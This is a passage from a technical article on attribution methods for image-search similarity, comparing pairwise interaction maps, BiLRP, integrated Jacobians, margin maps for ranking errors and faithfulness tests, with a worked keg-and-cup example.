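Like the first-order shortcut, the closed formula fails when an engine ranks by cosine or pools with attention. Hamilton and colleagues handle this by hiding regions in both images and sharing out the resulting scores with Shapley-Taylor indices, an extension of Shapley values to groups. The value of a set S, which can include regions from both images, is

v(S) = d(mask(x, S), mask(y, S))

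where d is again the similarity score. Each set has a dividend δ(S), the part of its value that its smaller subsets don't account for. If the keg's body and the cup's body score 6 together and nothing separately, their dividend is 6. The index of a pair collects the pair's own dividend and an equal share of the dividend of every larger set T that contains it:

φ(i, j) = Σ δ(T) / [ |T| (|T| − 1) / 2 ]

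The denominator is the number of pairs in T. Under the dot product, the larger sets in the example have no dividends, so the indices are again 6, −1, 0 and 0.

Computing every dividend is impossible for real images, so Hamilton and colleagues estimate the indices by random sampling. They do the same for Shapley values, but here they add a term for each pair of regions to the fitted model. In their tests on small, randomly initialised networks, this often matched the accuracy of an older estimation method with about a tenth as many scores.

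Baniecki and colleagues fit a similar model but choose the sets differently. Their method, FIxLIP, approximates the score of any masked pair by

e₀ + Σ e(i) + Σ e(i, j)

where the sums cover only the visible regions and pairs of visible regions. The pair terms can handle Plummer and colleagues' garments, which match if both have the special button or neither does. Suppose the score is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Then e₀ is 1, each button has a term of −1, and the pair has a term of 2. The model is right about all four combinations.

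The pair terms are weighted Banzhaf interactions, the counterpart for pairs of the weighted average in the previous section. With p again the probability that a region stays visible, a set with |M| of the N regions visible has the weight

p^|M| · (1 − p)^(N − |M|)

At p = 0.5, all sets count equally. Higher values give more weight to nearly complete pictures, and lower values give more weight to sparse fragments. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the method to a biomedical image-text encoder.

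The choice of method matters little under the dot product but a lot under cosine. The table compares the results for the keg and the cup. Hidden patches are set to zero, as is the cosine of an empty image, which is otherwise undefined. The second column divides each dot-product entry by the lengths of the two embeddings.

| Pair | Lengths held fixed | Shapley-Taylor | Banzhaf, p = 0.5 | Banzhaf, p = 0.7 |
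|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keg body, cup body | 0.775 | 0.786 | 0.732 | 0.611 |
| Keg top, cup handle | −0.129 | −0.642 | −0.462 | −0.303 |
| Keg body, cup handle | 0 | 0.115 | 0.173 | 0.186 |
| Keg top, cup body | 0 | 0.135 | 0.203 | 0.228 |

The value for the top and the handle varies most. When these are the only visible regions, their vectors point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1, however little they contribute to the full images. The Shapley-Taylor index gives this comparison much more weight than the Banzhaf interaction at p = 0.7 does. The last two pairs share no active channel, but they get positive values because revealing one region changes the length of its image's embedding and so weakens the conflict between the top and the handle. The Shapley-Taylor indices also assign 0.105 to the pair of regions within the keg and 0.146 to the pair within the cup, and they add up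 to the score of 0.645 only when these are included.

In all four columns, the two bodies rank first, and the top and the handle have a negative value. Those findings are safe to report from a table computed under cosine similarity, but the exact values depend on the method, and a small positive entry may reflect only the change in length.

Baniecki and colleagues also save computation by masking the two images separately. The engine encodes the query and the result independently, so each masked query can be compared with every masked result with almost no extra computation. With 1,000 masked copies of each image, the network encodes 2,000 images, and simple arithmetic on the encodings gives a million scores. In their experiments, this made the scoring more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about 5 times faster. The method works because each region is hidden or left visible independently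 of the others. Nobody knows whether the weights for Shapley interactions can be separated in the same way.

### Tracing the score back through the network

When an engineer has access to the network's internal values, two other methods avoid hiding anything. The first, BiLRP, comes from Eberle and colleagues and builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP starts with an output of the network and works backwards. At each layer, a neuron passes its share of the output, called its relevance, to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. BiLRP uses this procedure as follows:

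1. Compute the embeddings of both images.
2. Take one embedding channel and use LRP to divide its value among the query's pixels, then do the same for the result.
3. Multiply each query pixel's share by each result pixel's share. This is called an outer product and gives a table of pixel pairs for that channel.
4. Repeat for every channel and add up the tables.

As a formula, with m standing for the channel,

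R(i, j) = Σ Rₘ(i) · R′ₘ(j)

In the example, the keg's average of 2 in the outline channel comes entirely from the keg's body, and the cup's 3 comes entirely from the cup's body, so the entry for the two bodies is 2 × 3 = 6. The metal channel adds nothing because the cup's value is 0. In the valve channel, the keg's 1 comes from its top and the cup's −1 comes from its handle, so the entry for the top and the handle is −1. BiLRP therefore reproduces the table of 6, −1, 0 and 0.

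Within the network, neuron j receives the relevance

R(j) = Σₖ [ a(j) ρ(w(j, k)) / Σⱼ a(j) ρ(w(j, k)) ] · R(k)

from the neurons k in the layer above, where a is a neuron's activation and w a connection weight. The function ρ(w) = w + γ · max(0, w) boosts positive weights by a factor that the engineer sets with γ. With γ = 0, the method reduces to multiplying gradients by inputs, which becomes noisy in deep networks. Eberle and colleagues used 0.5 in the layers nearest the pixels and lowered it in stages to 0 at the top.

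The entries provably add up exactly to the dot product if the network uses only rectifiers, which turn negative values into zero, and has no biases, which are constants added to neurons' inputs. Practical networks usually have biases, so the total can differ from the score.

Vision transformers, which most current engines use, contain operations that the original rules don't cover. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) extends BiLRP to text transformers with rules designed to preserve the total relevance. For images, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found in *HiLRP* that a rule that treats the attention weights as fixed kept 0.82 of the relevance, while an earlier rule that also propagates relevance through the calculation of those weights kept only 0.29. They also hold the embeddings' lengths fixed under cosine similarity, because otherwise the relevance adds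 up to zero, as the Grad-CAM shares did in the previous section.

HiLRP produces first-order maps, but BiLRP consists of ordinary LRP passes, so HiLRP's rules could in principle supply the shares for each channel. An engineer who tries this should check the total, since Nishankar and colleagues found that maps with badly wrong totals could still mark the right object.

The second method, integrated Jacobians, extends integrated gradients to two inputs. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that records how strongly each embedding channel responds to each input feature. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, blend each input in from an uninformative reference, such as a black image, and average the Jacobians along the way. If x₀ and y₀ are the references and J and J′ the averaged Jacobians, the entry for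 features i and j is

A(i, j) = Σₖ [ x(i) − x₀(i) ] · J(k, i) · J′(k, j) · [ y(j) − y₀(j) ]

with the sum running over the embedding channels k. Apart from a numerical error that shrinks with more steps, the table adds up to

s(x, y) − s(x₀, y) − s(x, y₀) + s(x₀, y₀)

This equals the score only if the last three terms cancel or are close to zero, as they would be for an uninformative reference. Checking this takes three extra comparisons. For the keg and the cup, the method matches the closed formula exactly, because average pooling is linear and so its Jacobian is constant.

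*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey of the equivalent methods for text, notes that BiLRP and integrated Jacobians both multiply two Jacobian-like matrices. BiLRP computes these matrices using propagation rules for each layer, while integrated Jacobians use gradients averaged over many blended inputs.

Moeller and colleagues developed their version for models that compare images with captions, but it also works for two images if the same encoder processes both. The table then has an entry for each pair of patches, one from each image. In their examples, they draw a box around an object in the left image, add up the entries for the patches inside it and display the result as a heatmap on the right image. An engineer could draw a box around the keg's body and see which parts of the cup it matched.

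They normally attribute to the second-to-last hidden layer and use 50 steps, because attributing to the pixels takes a lot of computation. By that layer, a transformer has mixed information between patches several times, so an entry for the cup's handle may also reflect the cup's body.

### What BiLRP found in pairs of images

The most detailed published examples for pairs of images come from Eberle and colleagues (2020), who used VGG-16, a classifier much older than the encoders in current engines. They scaled pairs of ordinary photographs to 128 by 128 pixels and computed the dot product of the network's last feature maps, after randomly projecting the features onto 100 dimensions to save time.

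Some matches were what a person would expect. When an image was compared with itself, the animal's eyes, nose and ears contributed most to the similarity, and when two aeroplanes were compared, their front sections did. In another pair, BiLRP traced the similarity to a horse's muzzle and a sheep's head. This is the closest published parallel to the keg and the cup, because the network matched parts of two different kinds of object. The table doesn't show whether the outline, the fur or something else made the two parts similar.

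It is risky to guess the match from the pictures. In another pair, the similarity came from a small white calf at the right of the first image, although the researchers had expected the large animals in the two photographs to match. In a cluttered pair with a cat in each picture, the network didn't match the cats, and many of the entries were negative.

The researchers also examined illustrations from early astronomy textbooks that differed only by a rotation. The similarity scores were high, but BiLRP traced most of the similarity to elements at the centre and the border that hadn't moved, so the high scores alone don't show that the network recognises a pattern after it has turned. Sports videos gave mixed results. For a diver turning in the air, the contributions followed the rotating body. For a footballer taking a corner kick, a sizeable part of the similarity came from the motionless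 corner flag, and for a golfer, some came from a small red object in the grass.

The design of the similarity score probably explains part of this. The feature maps were not pooled, so the dot product compared each cell only with the cell at the same position in the other image. A part that moves to another cell is therefore no longer compared with its counterpart. An engine with average pooling doesn't have this restriction, so the findings about rotation may not apply to it. The examples are also hand-picked, so they don't show how often such surprises occur.

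### Findings on newer encoders

Unexpected matches also appear in more recent models. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues applied BiLRP to medical and general-purpose encoders in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) and found similarities that rested on written labels, logos and people in the background.

Most other evidence concerns CLIP and similar models, which compare images with text. Moeller and colleagues selected photographs containing two different objects that were both named in the caption. The contribution between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1 percent of cases, and the contribution between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6 percent. Mismatches therefore often lower the score in these models, as the mismatch between the valve and the handle does in the fictional engine.

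The same study examined cases in which the table failed to link a word to its object, and about half involved scenes such as kitchens, bathrooms and sports grounds, where certain objects usually appear together. If the same is true when an engine compares two images, a keg and a cup photographed in similar bars might match partly because of their surroundings, and a table could show this.

Baniecki and colleagues found that CLIP's strongest interaction for one picture and its caption linked the word "doll" to an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". A first-order map could have marked both the word and the patch without showing that CLIP had matched them.

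With newer image encoders, the maps for different results can also be hard to tell apart. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) used LRP with DINOv3 to explain how images of animals relate to training examples. The embeddings had high cosine similarities to one another, so LRP started from nearly the same values and produced maps that looked alike. In a search engine, the query's map for the cup could be almost identical to its map for the second keg, even when the two results' scores differ enough to change the ranking.

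Researchers still use integrated Jacobians on current models. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026), for example, uses them to link words to image patches in a study of where people look. There is much less evidence on image pairs than on image-caption pairs.

### Choosing a method and reading the table

The choice depends mainly on how much of the network an engineer can access and how it pools its features.

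| Method | Access needed | Main computation for one pair | What the entries add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed formula | final feature map | one pass per image | the dot product, with baselines of zero |
| Shapley-Taylor, by sampling | embeddings of altered images | thousands of masked pairs | the full score minus the fully masked one, with single regions and pairs within an image included |
| Weighted Banzhaf | embeddings of altered images | hundreds or thousands of masked copies per image | no fixed total |
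| BiLRP | all layers, with a rule for each | one backward pass per channel and image | the dot product, for rectifier networks without biases |
| Integrated Jacobians | gradients | about 50 steps per image, with gradients for every channel | the score, if the references are uninformative |

BiLRP needs 1,536 backward passes for a 768-channel embedding, or 200 if the embedding is first projected to 100 dimensions. Integrated Jacobians need 768 gradients at each of 50 steps, or 38,400 per image, but stopping at a late hidden layer keeps each calculation short.

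The number of pairs limits the sampling methods. Two images with 49 regions each have 4,753 possible pairs, including those within an image, so the fit needs at least that many scores. With 196 patches per image, as in a common CLIP model, there are 76,636 pairs. To reduce the number, Baniecki and colleagues first compute each region's individual share, then fit pairs only among the 72 regions with the largest shares. This filter may drop an important region that adds 6 with one partner and subtracts 6 with another, because its individual share is near zero.

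Such a table is too large to read entry by entry. Two 7-by-7 grids have 2,401 pairs across the images, and two 14-by-14 grids have 38,416. Eberle and colleagues merge pixels into 8-by-8 blocks and draw lines between the matching blocks, red for positive contributions and blue for negative ones, with stronger contributions more opaque. This works when a few pairs dominate, but otherwise the lines soon cover the pictures.

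Hamilton et al. and Moeller et al. both select a region in one image and project its entries onto the other, which is easier to read. But someone has to choose the region, and a person who suspects that the keg's body caused the match may never select the background.

A more systematic way to diagnose a mistake is to outline the main parts of both images, including the background, and add up the entries for each pair of parts. This reduces thousands of numbers to a table as small as the one for the keg and the cup. Positive and negative entries need separate totals, because otherwise a strong match and a strong conflict within the same pair of parts would cancel out and look like no relationship.

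## Asking why the wrong image beat the right one

The maps of the keg and the cup explain why the cup scored 5, but not why it ranked first. If the second keg had scored 7, the engine would have ranked the two correctly, and the maps of the cup would have been the same. The error is in the margin, the cup's score minus the second keg's, so a diagnosis has to break down that margin.

*A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (Cheng, 2026) gives the general version of this argument. Applying any strictly increasing function to all the scores, such as doubling them, leaves their order unchanged. The ranking therefore depends only on the sign of the difference between each pair of scores, not on the size of the scores.

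### Splitting the margin across the query

Both scores involve the same query, which makes the query the natural place to show the comparison. A query region's share of the margin is its share of the wrong result's score minus its share of the right result's score, with the same method and baseline for both. With average pooling, a dot product and a baseline of zeros, the share of patch i is

m(i) = (1/n) · qᵢ · (w̄ − r̄)

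where n is the number of patches in the query, w̄ is the wrong result's average vector and r̄ is the right result's. A positive value means that the region favoured the wrong result.

Subtracting the second keg's average from the cup's gives (3, 0, −1) − (0, 2, 2) = (3, −2, −3). The query's body therefore gets ½ × (4 × 3 − 2 × 2) = 4, and its top gets ½ × (2 × −3) = −3.

| Region of the query | Share of the cup's score | Share of the second keg's score | Share of the margin |
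|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Top | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In the cup's own map, the body outweighs the top by six to one, so the valve seems unimportant. The body and valve are much closer in the margin. Increasing the valve channel's weight by slightly more than a third would move the second keg into first place.

Cheng converts these shares to percentages by dividing each absolute value by the sum of all the absolute values, which gives the body 57 percent of the influence and the top 43 percent. Expressing them as percentages of the margin doesn't work, because the body would get 400 percent. Cheng also proves that only the absolute-value rule keeps the other shares unchanged when someone splits one factor's influence into smaller parts. In an image, cutting the body into two pieces therefore leaves the top at 43 percent, as long as both pieces favour the same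 result.

Cosine similarity causes less trouble here than it did for a single score. Every result's score is divided by the same query vector length, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. Each score is then the dot product of the query vector and the result's vector scaled to length one, and with average pooling this splits exactly among the query's patches. The body gets 1.19 and the top −1.02, so the cup still wins narrowly.

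### Why subtracting two heatmaps can fail

Comparing separate heatmaps of the query, one for each result, works with the raw shares, as the table shows, but most software drops negative values and rescales each map so that its brightest region equals 1. The cup's map then has 1 for the body and 0 for the top, and the second keg's map has 1 for both. Subtracting the keg's map from the cup's gives 0 for the body and −1 for the top, so the result no longer shows that the body put the cup ahead. Cheng recommends attributing the margin directly because explaining two scores separately can introduce baseline or scaling effects unrelated to the comparison.

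Recommender systems provide some evidence that this matters in practice. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) looked for the items in a user's history that put one recommendation above another. They trained one explainer on the comparison itself and built another by combining separate explanations of each recommendation. They then removed the items each explainer marked, most important first, until the two recommendations changed places.

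With film ratings and a standard recommender, the explainer trained on the comparison reversed 80 percent of pairs, after removing 24 items on average. The combined explainer reversed 65 percent, after removing 31. The explainer trained on the comparison did better on both measures in all six pairings of dataset and recommender, though in one pairing it led by only one percentage point and one item. The evidence is indirect, because the tests used viewing histories rather than photographs and the combined explainer multiplied its two masks rather than subtracting them.

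The same measure suits image search. An engineer can cover the query's regions in order of their share of the margin and count how many must be covered before the right result outscores the wrong one. In the example, covering one region, the body, is enough, because it lowers the cup's score to −1 and the second keg's to 2.

With attention pooling and other nonlinear steps, the margin is still exact, but there is more than one valid way to split it, so the choice of method matters again. Cheng's example is a score that multiplies two features. If the wrong result has the values 3 and 2 and the right one has 1 and 1, the scores are 6 and 1 and the margin is 5. Going from the right result's values to the wrong one's, changing the first feature first credits the two features with 2 and 3, while changing the second first credits them with 4 and 1. Cheng proves that the split doesn't depend on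 the path between the two results only when the features don't interact, so a margin map from such an engine needs to be labeled with the method used to make it.

### Using the right result as the baseline

A map can also show the margin on the wrong result, with the right one as the baseline. In the closed-form map, the second keg's patches replace the zeros. The cup's body gets ½ × (12 − 4) = 4 and its handle gets ½ × (−2 − 4) = −3. These numbers match those on the query only by coincidence.

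Hamilton and colleagues illustrate this with two pictures of guitar players. Without another result as a baseline, the map of their similarity marks the guitar. When the baseline is the second-best result, a picture of a guitar, the map marks the player instead. Both results contain a guitar, so the guitar can't explain why one beat the other. This single example explains a correct ranking rather than a mistake.

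The method has a weakness that matters for ordinary photographs. At each position in the wrong image, it subtracts whatever the right image has at the same position. Suppose another keg also scores 4, with 3 from its body and 1 from its valve. If its parts line up with the cup's, the cup's body gets 6 − 3 = 3 and its handle gets −1 − 1 = −2. If the keg is the other way up, they get 5 and −4. The margin is 1 both times, but the map has changed because of how someone placed the keg. (The second keg hides the problem, because its body and valve contribute 2 each.)

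Aligned portraits might meet this condition, but product photographs rarely do. Filling every position with the right image's average vector removes the dependence on layout, but it only lowers every value in the cup's ordinary map by the same amount, here 2. A map on the query avoids the problem because both comparisons use the same pixels in the same places.

### Maps from three images

Another approach computes maps from a triplet. Zheng, Karanam and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Similarity Attention*, weight each channel k of the embedding by

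w(k) = (1 − |a(k) − p(k)|) · |a(k) − n(k)|

where a is the query's embedding, p belongs to the image that should be close to it and n to the image that should be far away. The first factor is large when the query and the close image agree on the channel, and the second is large when the query and the distant image differ. In a numerical example from their follow-up paper, Zheng and colleagues get a first factor of 0.98 from entries of 0.80 and 0.78, and a second factor of 0.98 from entries of 0.99 and 0.01. A channel needs both to get a high weight. The method then multiplies each embedding by the weights, adds up the result and computes a gradient map of that sum for each image. For two cats and a dog, the maps mark the cats' faces and the dog's face and ears.

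These maps explain why a network got a triplet right. To study an error, an engineer can swap the roles and treat the cup as the image that should be close. With embeddings of length one, the outline, metal and valve channels then get weights of 0.71, 0.18 and 0.08. With the second keg correctly treated as the close image, they get 0.02, 0.29 and 0.51. The network therefore matched the query to the cup mainly by outline, when it should have matched it to the second keg mainly by valve and metal.

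Neither set of weights splits the margin into its parts, because no weight can be negative. With the roles swapped, for example, the top of the query gets a small positive value even though it counted against the cup.

### A test with known answers

It is hard to tell whether a comparison map is right, because nobody knows in advance which region made a network prefer one photograph to another. Williford, May and Byrne (2020) solve this in *Explainable Face Recognition* by creating pairs of faces that differ in only one place. They work with triplets because earlier research had found that the area around the eyes and nose dominates the similarity of almost any two faces, so a map of one pair shows little about why the system preferred one person to another. A search diagnosis needs the margin for the same reason.

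Their test, which they call the inpainting game, has four steps:

1. Take two photographs of one person, and use image-generating software to replace one feature, such as the nose, in a copy of each.
2. Give the attribution method the first original, the second original and the altered copy of the second. It has to mark the parts of the first photograph that match the original better than the altered copy.
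3. Replace the marked pixels in the first photograph with pixels from its own altered copy, which the method has never seen.
4. Check whether the network now matches the blended face to the altered identity.

A good method changes the match while marking few pixels outside the altered feature. The researchers altered eight regions in each of 561 photographs of 95 people and built 3,648 triplets from them. They kept a triplet only if the network under test treated the original and the altered face as different people. For one network, ResNet-101, that left 543.

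The most accurate method on that network, called DISE, covers small patches of the first photograph, mostly around the eyes and nose, and measures the effect on the triplet penalty

max(0, |p − m|² − |p − n|² + α)

where p, m and n are the embeddings of the first photograph, the right match and the wrong match, and α is a constant. If the embeddings have length one, the two squared distances differ by exactly twice the cosine margin. DISE is therefore a form of occlusion applied to the margin.

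When the methods wrongly marked 1 percent of the unaltered pixels, DISE changed the match in 43.8 percent of the triplets. Subtree EBP, a second new method that traces the most influential internal nodes back to the pixels, changed it in 27.4 percent, and three older methods did so in 13.2 to 16.7 percent. With 5 percent of the unaltered pixels wrongly marked, the two new methods reached 81.6 and 79.2 percent. But subtree EBP did better than DISE on LightCNN, a shallower network.

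The two new methods differed most on eyebrows. At the stricter setting, DISE changed the match in 72.3 percent of the eyebrow triplets, and subtree EBP did so in 6.5 percent. Williford and colleagues attribute the gap to the network, which doesn't represent eyebrows separately from eyes, so a method that relies on its internal nodes can't separate them either. DISE doesn't have this limitation because it works by covering pixels.

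Passing this test doesn't guarantee a good map of why the cup outscored the keg, because a cup and a keg differ almost everywhere. But an engineer can build a small version of the test for products by painting out the second keg's valve and comparing the altered picture with the original. In the running example, removing the valve lowers the score from 4 to 2. A correct map of the difference assigns both points to the query's top and none to its body.

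### Swapping patches between the results

A map shows where the comparison went wrong, and a counterfactual shows what change would have reversed it. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, developed one for classifiers. To explain why a network labelled a bird as one species rather than another, they take a photograph of the second species and copy cells from its feature map into the first bird's:

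F* = (1 − a) · F + a · P · F′

F and F′ are the two feature maps, P rearranges the cells of the second, and a is a list of ones and zeros that selects the cells to replace. The search tries every pair of cells, keeps the swap that raises the score for the second species most, and repeats until the label changes. This took 5.3 swaps on average when the two species had similar features, and 7.4 when the researchers chose the second species at random.

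The equivalent for a search error is to copy cells from the cup into the second keg until the keg outscores the cup. Replacing the keg's body with the cup's raises the keg's score from 4 to 8, above the cup's 5. But replacing the keg's valve with the cup's body also raises the score to 8, and this produces an object with two bodies and no valve. With average pooling, a swap changes the score by the difference between the two cells' shares of it, so an unrestricted search adds no information to the first-order maps.

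Goyal and colleagues found similarly nonsensical swaps, including one that replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, therefore favour swaps between matching parts. They find these parts with a second network trained without labels, because the classifier's own features often differ between parts that look alike to a person. With swaps limited to matching parts, the running example has a clear answer, because exchanging the bodies puts the keg first, while exchanging its valve for the handle lowers its score to 1.

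The spliced feature map may still be one that no real photograph would produce. According to *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021), features from real images can introduce more artefacts than features from a generated counterfactual. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) continues the work on matching regions, but again for classifiers. Nobody appears to have tested patch swapping on an image search engine's ranking.

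### How close recent retrieval research comes

Retrieval research from 2025 and 2026 includes several related tools, but apparently no map of the margin between two retrieved images. The heatmaps in *InfoCIR* cover one result at a time. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shows how strongly a map depends on the image used for comparison. In a photograph of a dog and a car, the method marks the car when the reference is a car and the dog when the reference is a dog. Its maps are also signed, so a comparison of a bee with a fly shows that the wings bring the images closer and the stripes push them apart. An engineer could run the method once for each result, but would then have to reconcile two separate maps.

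*RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the wrong result in searches that match images with captions. It treats a highly ranked wrong result as a large part that fits the query plus a small "failure-causing residual" that doesn't. A language model first checks that the result isn't an acceptable alternative, and an instruction generator then describes the smallest edit that would make it correct. For the cup, the edit might be to remove the handle and add a valve. That explains why the cup is wrong, but the cup won because of its body, even though the handle lowered its score. The residual describes how the result differs in meaning from the query, and only the margin shows what the engine rewarded.

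### Choosing the right image

A database may hold dozens of kegs that the shopper would accept, and each gives a different margin map. Suppose a third keg stands upright in a wooden jacket that hides its valve. Its body has the vector (6, −4, 0), where the negative entry counts as evidence against metal, and its top has (0, 0, 0). Like the second keg, it scores 4, so it loses to the cup by the same margin. The channels in the example have labels, so the table can split the margin by channel as well as by region.

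| Share of the margin | Against the second keg | Against the third keg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query's body | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Query's top | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Outline channel | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Metal channel | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Valve channel | −3 | −1 | −2 |

The query's body favours the cup in both comparisons, but for different reasons. The cup beats the second keg on outline, largely because that keg is lying down. It has no advantage in outline over the third keg, but wins because the wooden jacket counts against the keg. An engineer who looked only at the second keg might blame the engine for relying on shape, when part of the problem was how the keg was positioned in that photograph.

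Goyal and colleagues measured how much the choice of comparison photograph matters for their classifier. The most decisive cell in the first image stayed the same 78 percent of the time when they changed the comparison photograph but kept the species, and 42 percent of the time when they changed the species. Vandenhende and colleagues draw their patches from several comparison images because a single one can mislead through differences in pose, scale or hidden parts.

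A margin map should likewise use several right answers of the same kind, all ranked below the wrong result and preferably some in the same pose as the query. With a dot product, the average of their maps equals a single map against their average embedding. The single map is quick to compute but hides how much the separate maps differ, so reporting the spread, such as 3 for the body with a range from 2 to 4, requires the separate maps. If a region's share changes sign between right answers, it explains only why the wrong image beat a particular photograph.

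## Checking that a map describes the model

A map can match what the engineer expected to see, such as a bright patch on the keg's body, and still misdescribe the engine. A faithful map predicts how the score changes when someone alters the regions it marks. If the engine had matched the keg to the cup because both stood on a steel counter, a faithful map would mark the counter, and many people would assume the software was broken.

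A map's appearance is an especially poor guide when the suspected cause is shape. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared classifiers' heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network, and found some of them strikingly similar. An edge detector applied to a cup draws the cup's outline, so an engineer who suspects a shape match could easily take a heatmap that resembles this outline as confirmation.

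### Blurring the marked pixels

The simplest test of faithfulness is to damage the marked pixels and measure the effect on the score. Hamilton and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Compute a map of one image in a pair and rank its pixels.
2. Blur a copy of the image with a 25-by-25-pixel filter.
3. Replace the top 30 percent of the original's pixels with the same pixels from the blurred copy.
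4. Record how far the cosine similarity to the other image drops. A larger drop means a more faithful map.

Their pairs came from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. For each photograph, they picked an object class at random and found the most similar training photograph that contained the same class. The table gives average results for two of their four networks: MoCo v2, trained contrastively on unlabelled images, and ResNet-50, trained as a classifier. The last column is the average gap between the sum of a map's shares and the total it should equal.

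| Method | Drop, MoCo v2 | Drop, ResNet-50 | Gap in the sum, MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP (Shapley values for nested squares) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Kernel SHAP (Shapley values for superpixels) | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients on features | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Shapley values on features | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.11 | – |
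| Search activation map | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

The slow methods that repeatedly hide parts of the image did best, and Grad-CAM was near the bottom. With MoCo v2, Partition SHAP, occlusion and Grad-CAM ranked in the same order on a set of product photographs, with drops of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20. The gap was much wider for a ResNet-50 trained specifically to compare birds, with drops of 0.49, 0.39 and 0.14. That is only one network, but it is a reason to be wary of Grad-CAM on an engine fine-tuned for search.

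The test may have favoured the Shapley methods because their baseline was the same blur that the test applied. LIME used the average colour instead and still reached 0.28, so the choice of fill can't explain the whole ranking. The comparison also has no random map, so it doesn't show how much blurring a random 30 percent of the picture would reduce the similarity.

The sum check in the last column takes little compute and catches programming errors, too few samples and too few integration steps. It can't show whether the shares are in the right places, because shares of −1 for the cup's body and 6 for its handle would also add up to 5. Occlusion and Banzhaf values don't have to add up to a particular total, so a gap there isn't a fault. Grad-CAM's average gap with ResNet-50 was 14.9, even though a cosine score can't exceed 1, so its values aren't parts of the score.

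The margin is the quantity to measure for a search mistake. In the running example, covering the query's body lowers the margin from 1 to −3, and covering its top raises it to 4. The margin map predicts both changes correctly because the fictional engine uses average pooling and a dot product. Such predictions could be wrong for a real engine.

### Removing regions one by one

Deletion curves test the order of the regions within the 30 percent, which a single test at 30 percent does not. The tester removes regions one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, and plots the score after each removal. If the ranking is good, the score falls early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from an empty image and adds the regions in the same order, so a larger area is better.

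Moeller and colleagues ran both tests on CLIP, removing patches from the image and leaving the caption intact. On OpenAI's original model, the area under the deletion curve was 16.33 for their integrated Jacobians and 20.47 for a random order. None of the four rival methods clearly beat the random order, with areas ranging from 20.25 to 23.97. The worst result came from multiplying each patch's final vector by each word's, which is close to the patch matching described earlier. Without the random order for comparison, the falling curves from all of these methods would have looked respectable.

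A ranking of single regions cannot express effects that depend on pairs, such as matching buttons on two garments. Baniecki and colleagues therefore do not use a fixed order. For each number of regions, they search for the sets with the highest and lowest scores predicted by their model of single regions and pairs. They then measure the actual scores of these sets, plot them against the number of regions, and take the area between the two curves.

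On 1,000 captioned images, their method found regions that gradient-based maps had missed and whose removal raised CLIP's similarity score. The results for SigLIP 2 were similar, although faithfulness declined as the number of patches grew. They also hid random sets of regions and compared the actual ranking of the scores with the ranking each explanation predicted. The rank correlation for the existing methods was only about 0.5.

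They also extended the pointing game, which checks whether a map points to the right object. They combined four pictures into a collage, wrote a caption that named up to four of the objects, and measured how much of the total interaction had the right sign, which is positive between a word and its own picture and negative between a word and another picture. With four objects named, a leading first-order method scored 0.28, compared with 0.25 for random values. Shapley interactions scored 0.86 and integrated Jacobians 0.92. First-order methods can hardly do well on this test because they give a region the same value for every word.

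In tests by Baniecki and colleagues, integrated Jacobians won the pointing game but did poorly on deletion curves. The researchers suspect this is because the method leaves out the effects of single regions and of pairs of regions within one input. They also removed parts of the image and the caption together to produce the curves, whereas Moeller and colleagues altered one input at a time. Altering one input at a time is more relevant to an engineer who wants to know what happens when part of the query changes and the results are held fixed.

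Another weakness of the pointing game is that it assumes the model recognises the objects. A low score could come from a bad map or from a model that doesn't recognise the objects. With four objects, SigLIP 2 scored 0.89 and CLIP scored 0.85 at the same size, and either the maps or the models' recognition could explain the difference.

Hamilton and colleagues used a different test for tables that link two photographs. They selected an object in one image by its hand-drawn outline, used the table to find its counterpart in the other, hid everything else and measured the remaining similarity. With MoCo v2, scores ranged from 0.69 for occlusion to 0.74 for LIME and Kernel SHAP, so the choice of method mattered less than for first-order maps.

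*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) still relies mainly on insertion curves, and compares its design choices on 100 images that a large CLIP model had classified correctly. Correct answers may be easier to map than mistakes. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) looked for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a classifier's answer. The average set was larger for wrong answers than for right ones in all 15 classifiers. For one ConvNeXt model, it took up 12.2 percent of the image when the answer was wrong and 7.5 percent when it was right. If search engines behave similarly, the evidence behind a bad result will be more spread out than the evidence behind a good one, and a test that removes only the brightest few patches may miss much of it.

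### Randomising the weights

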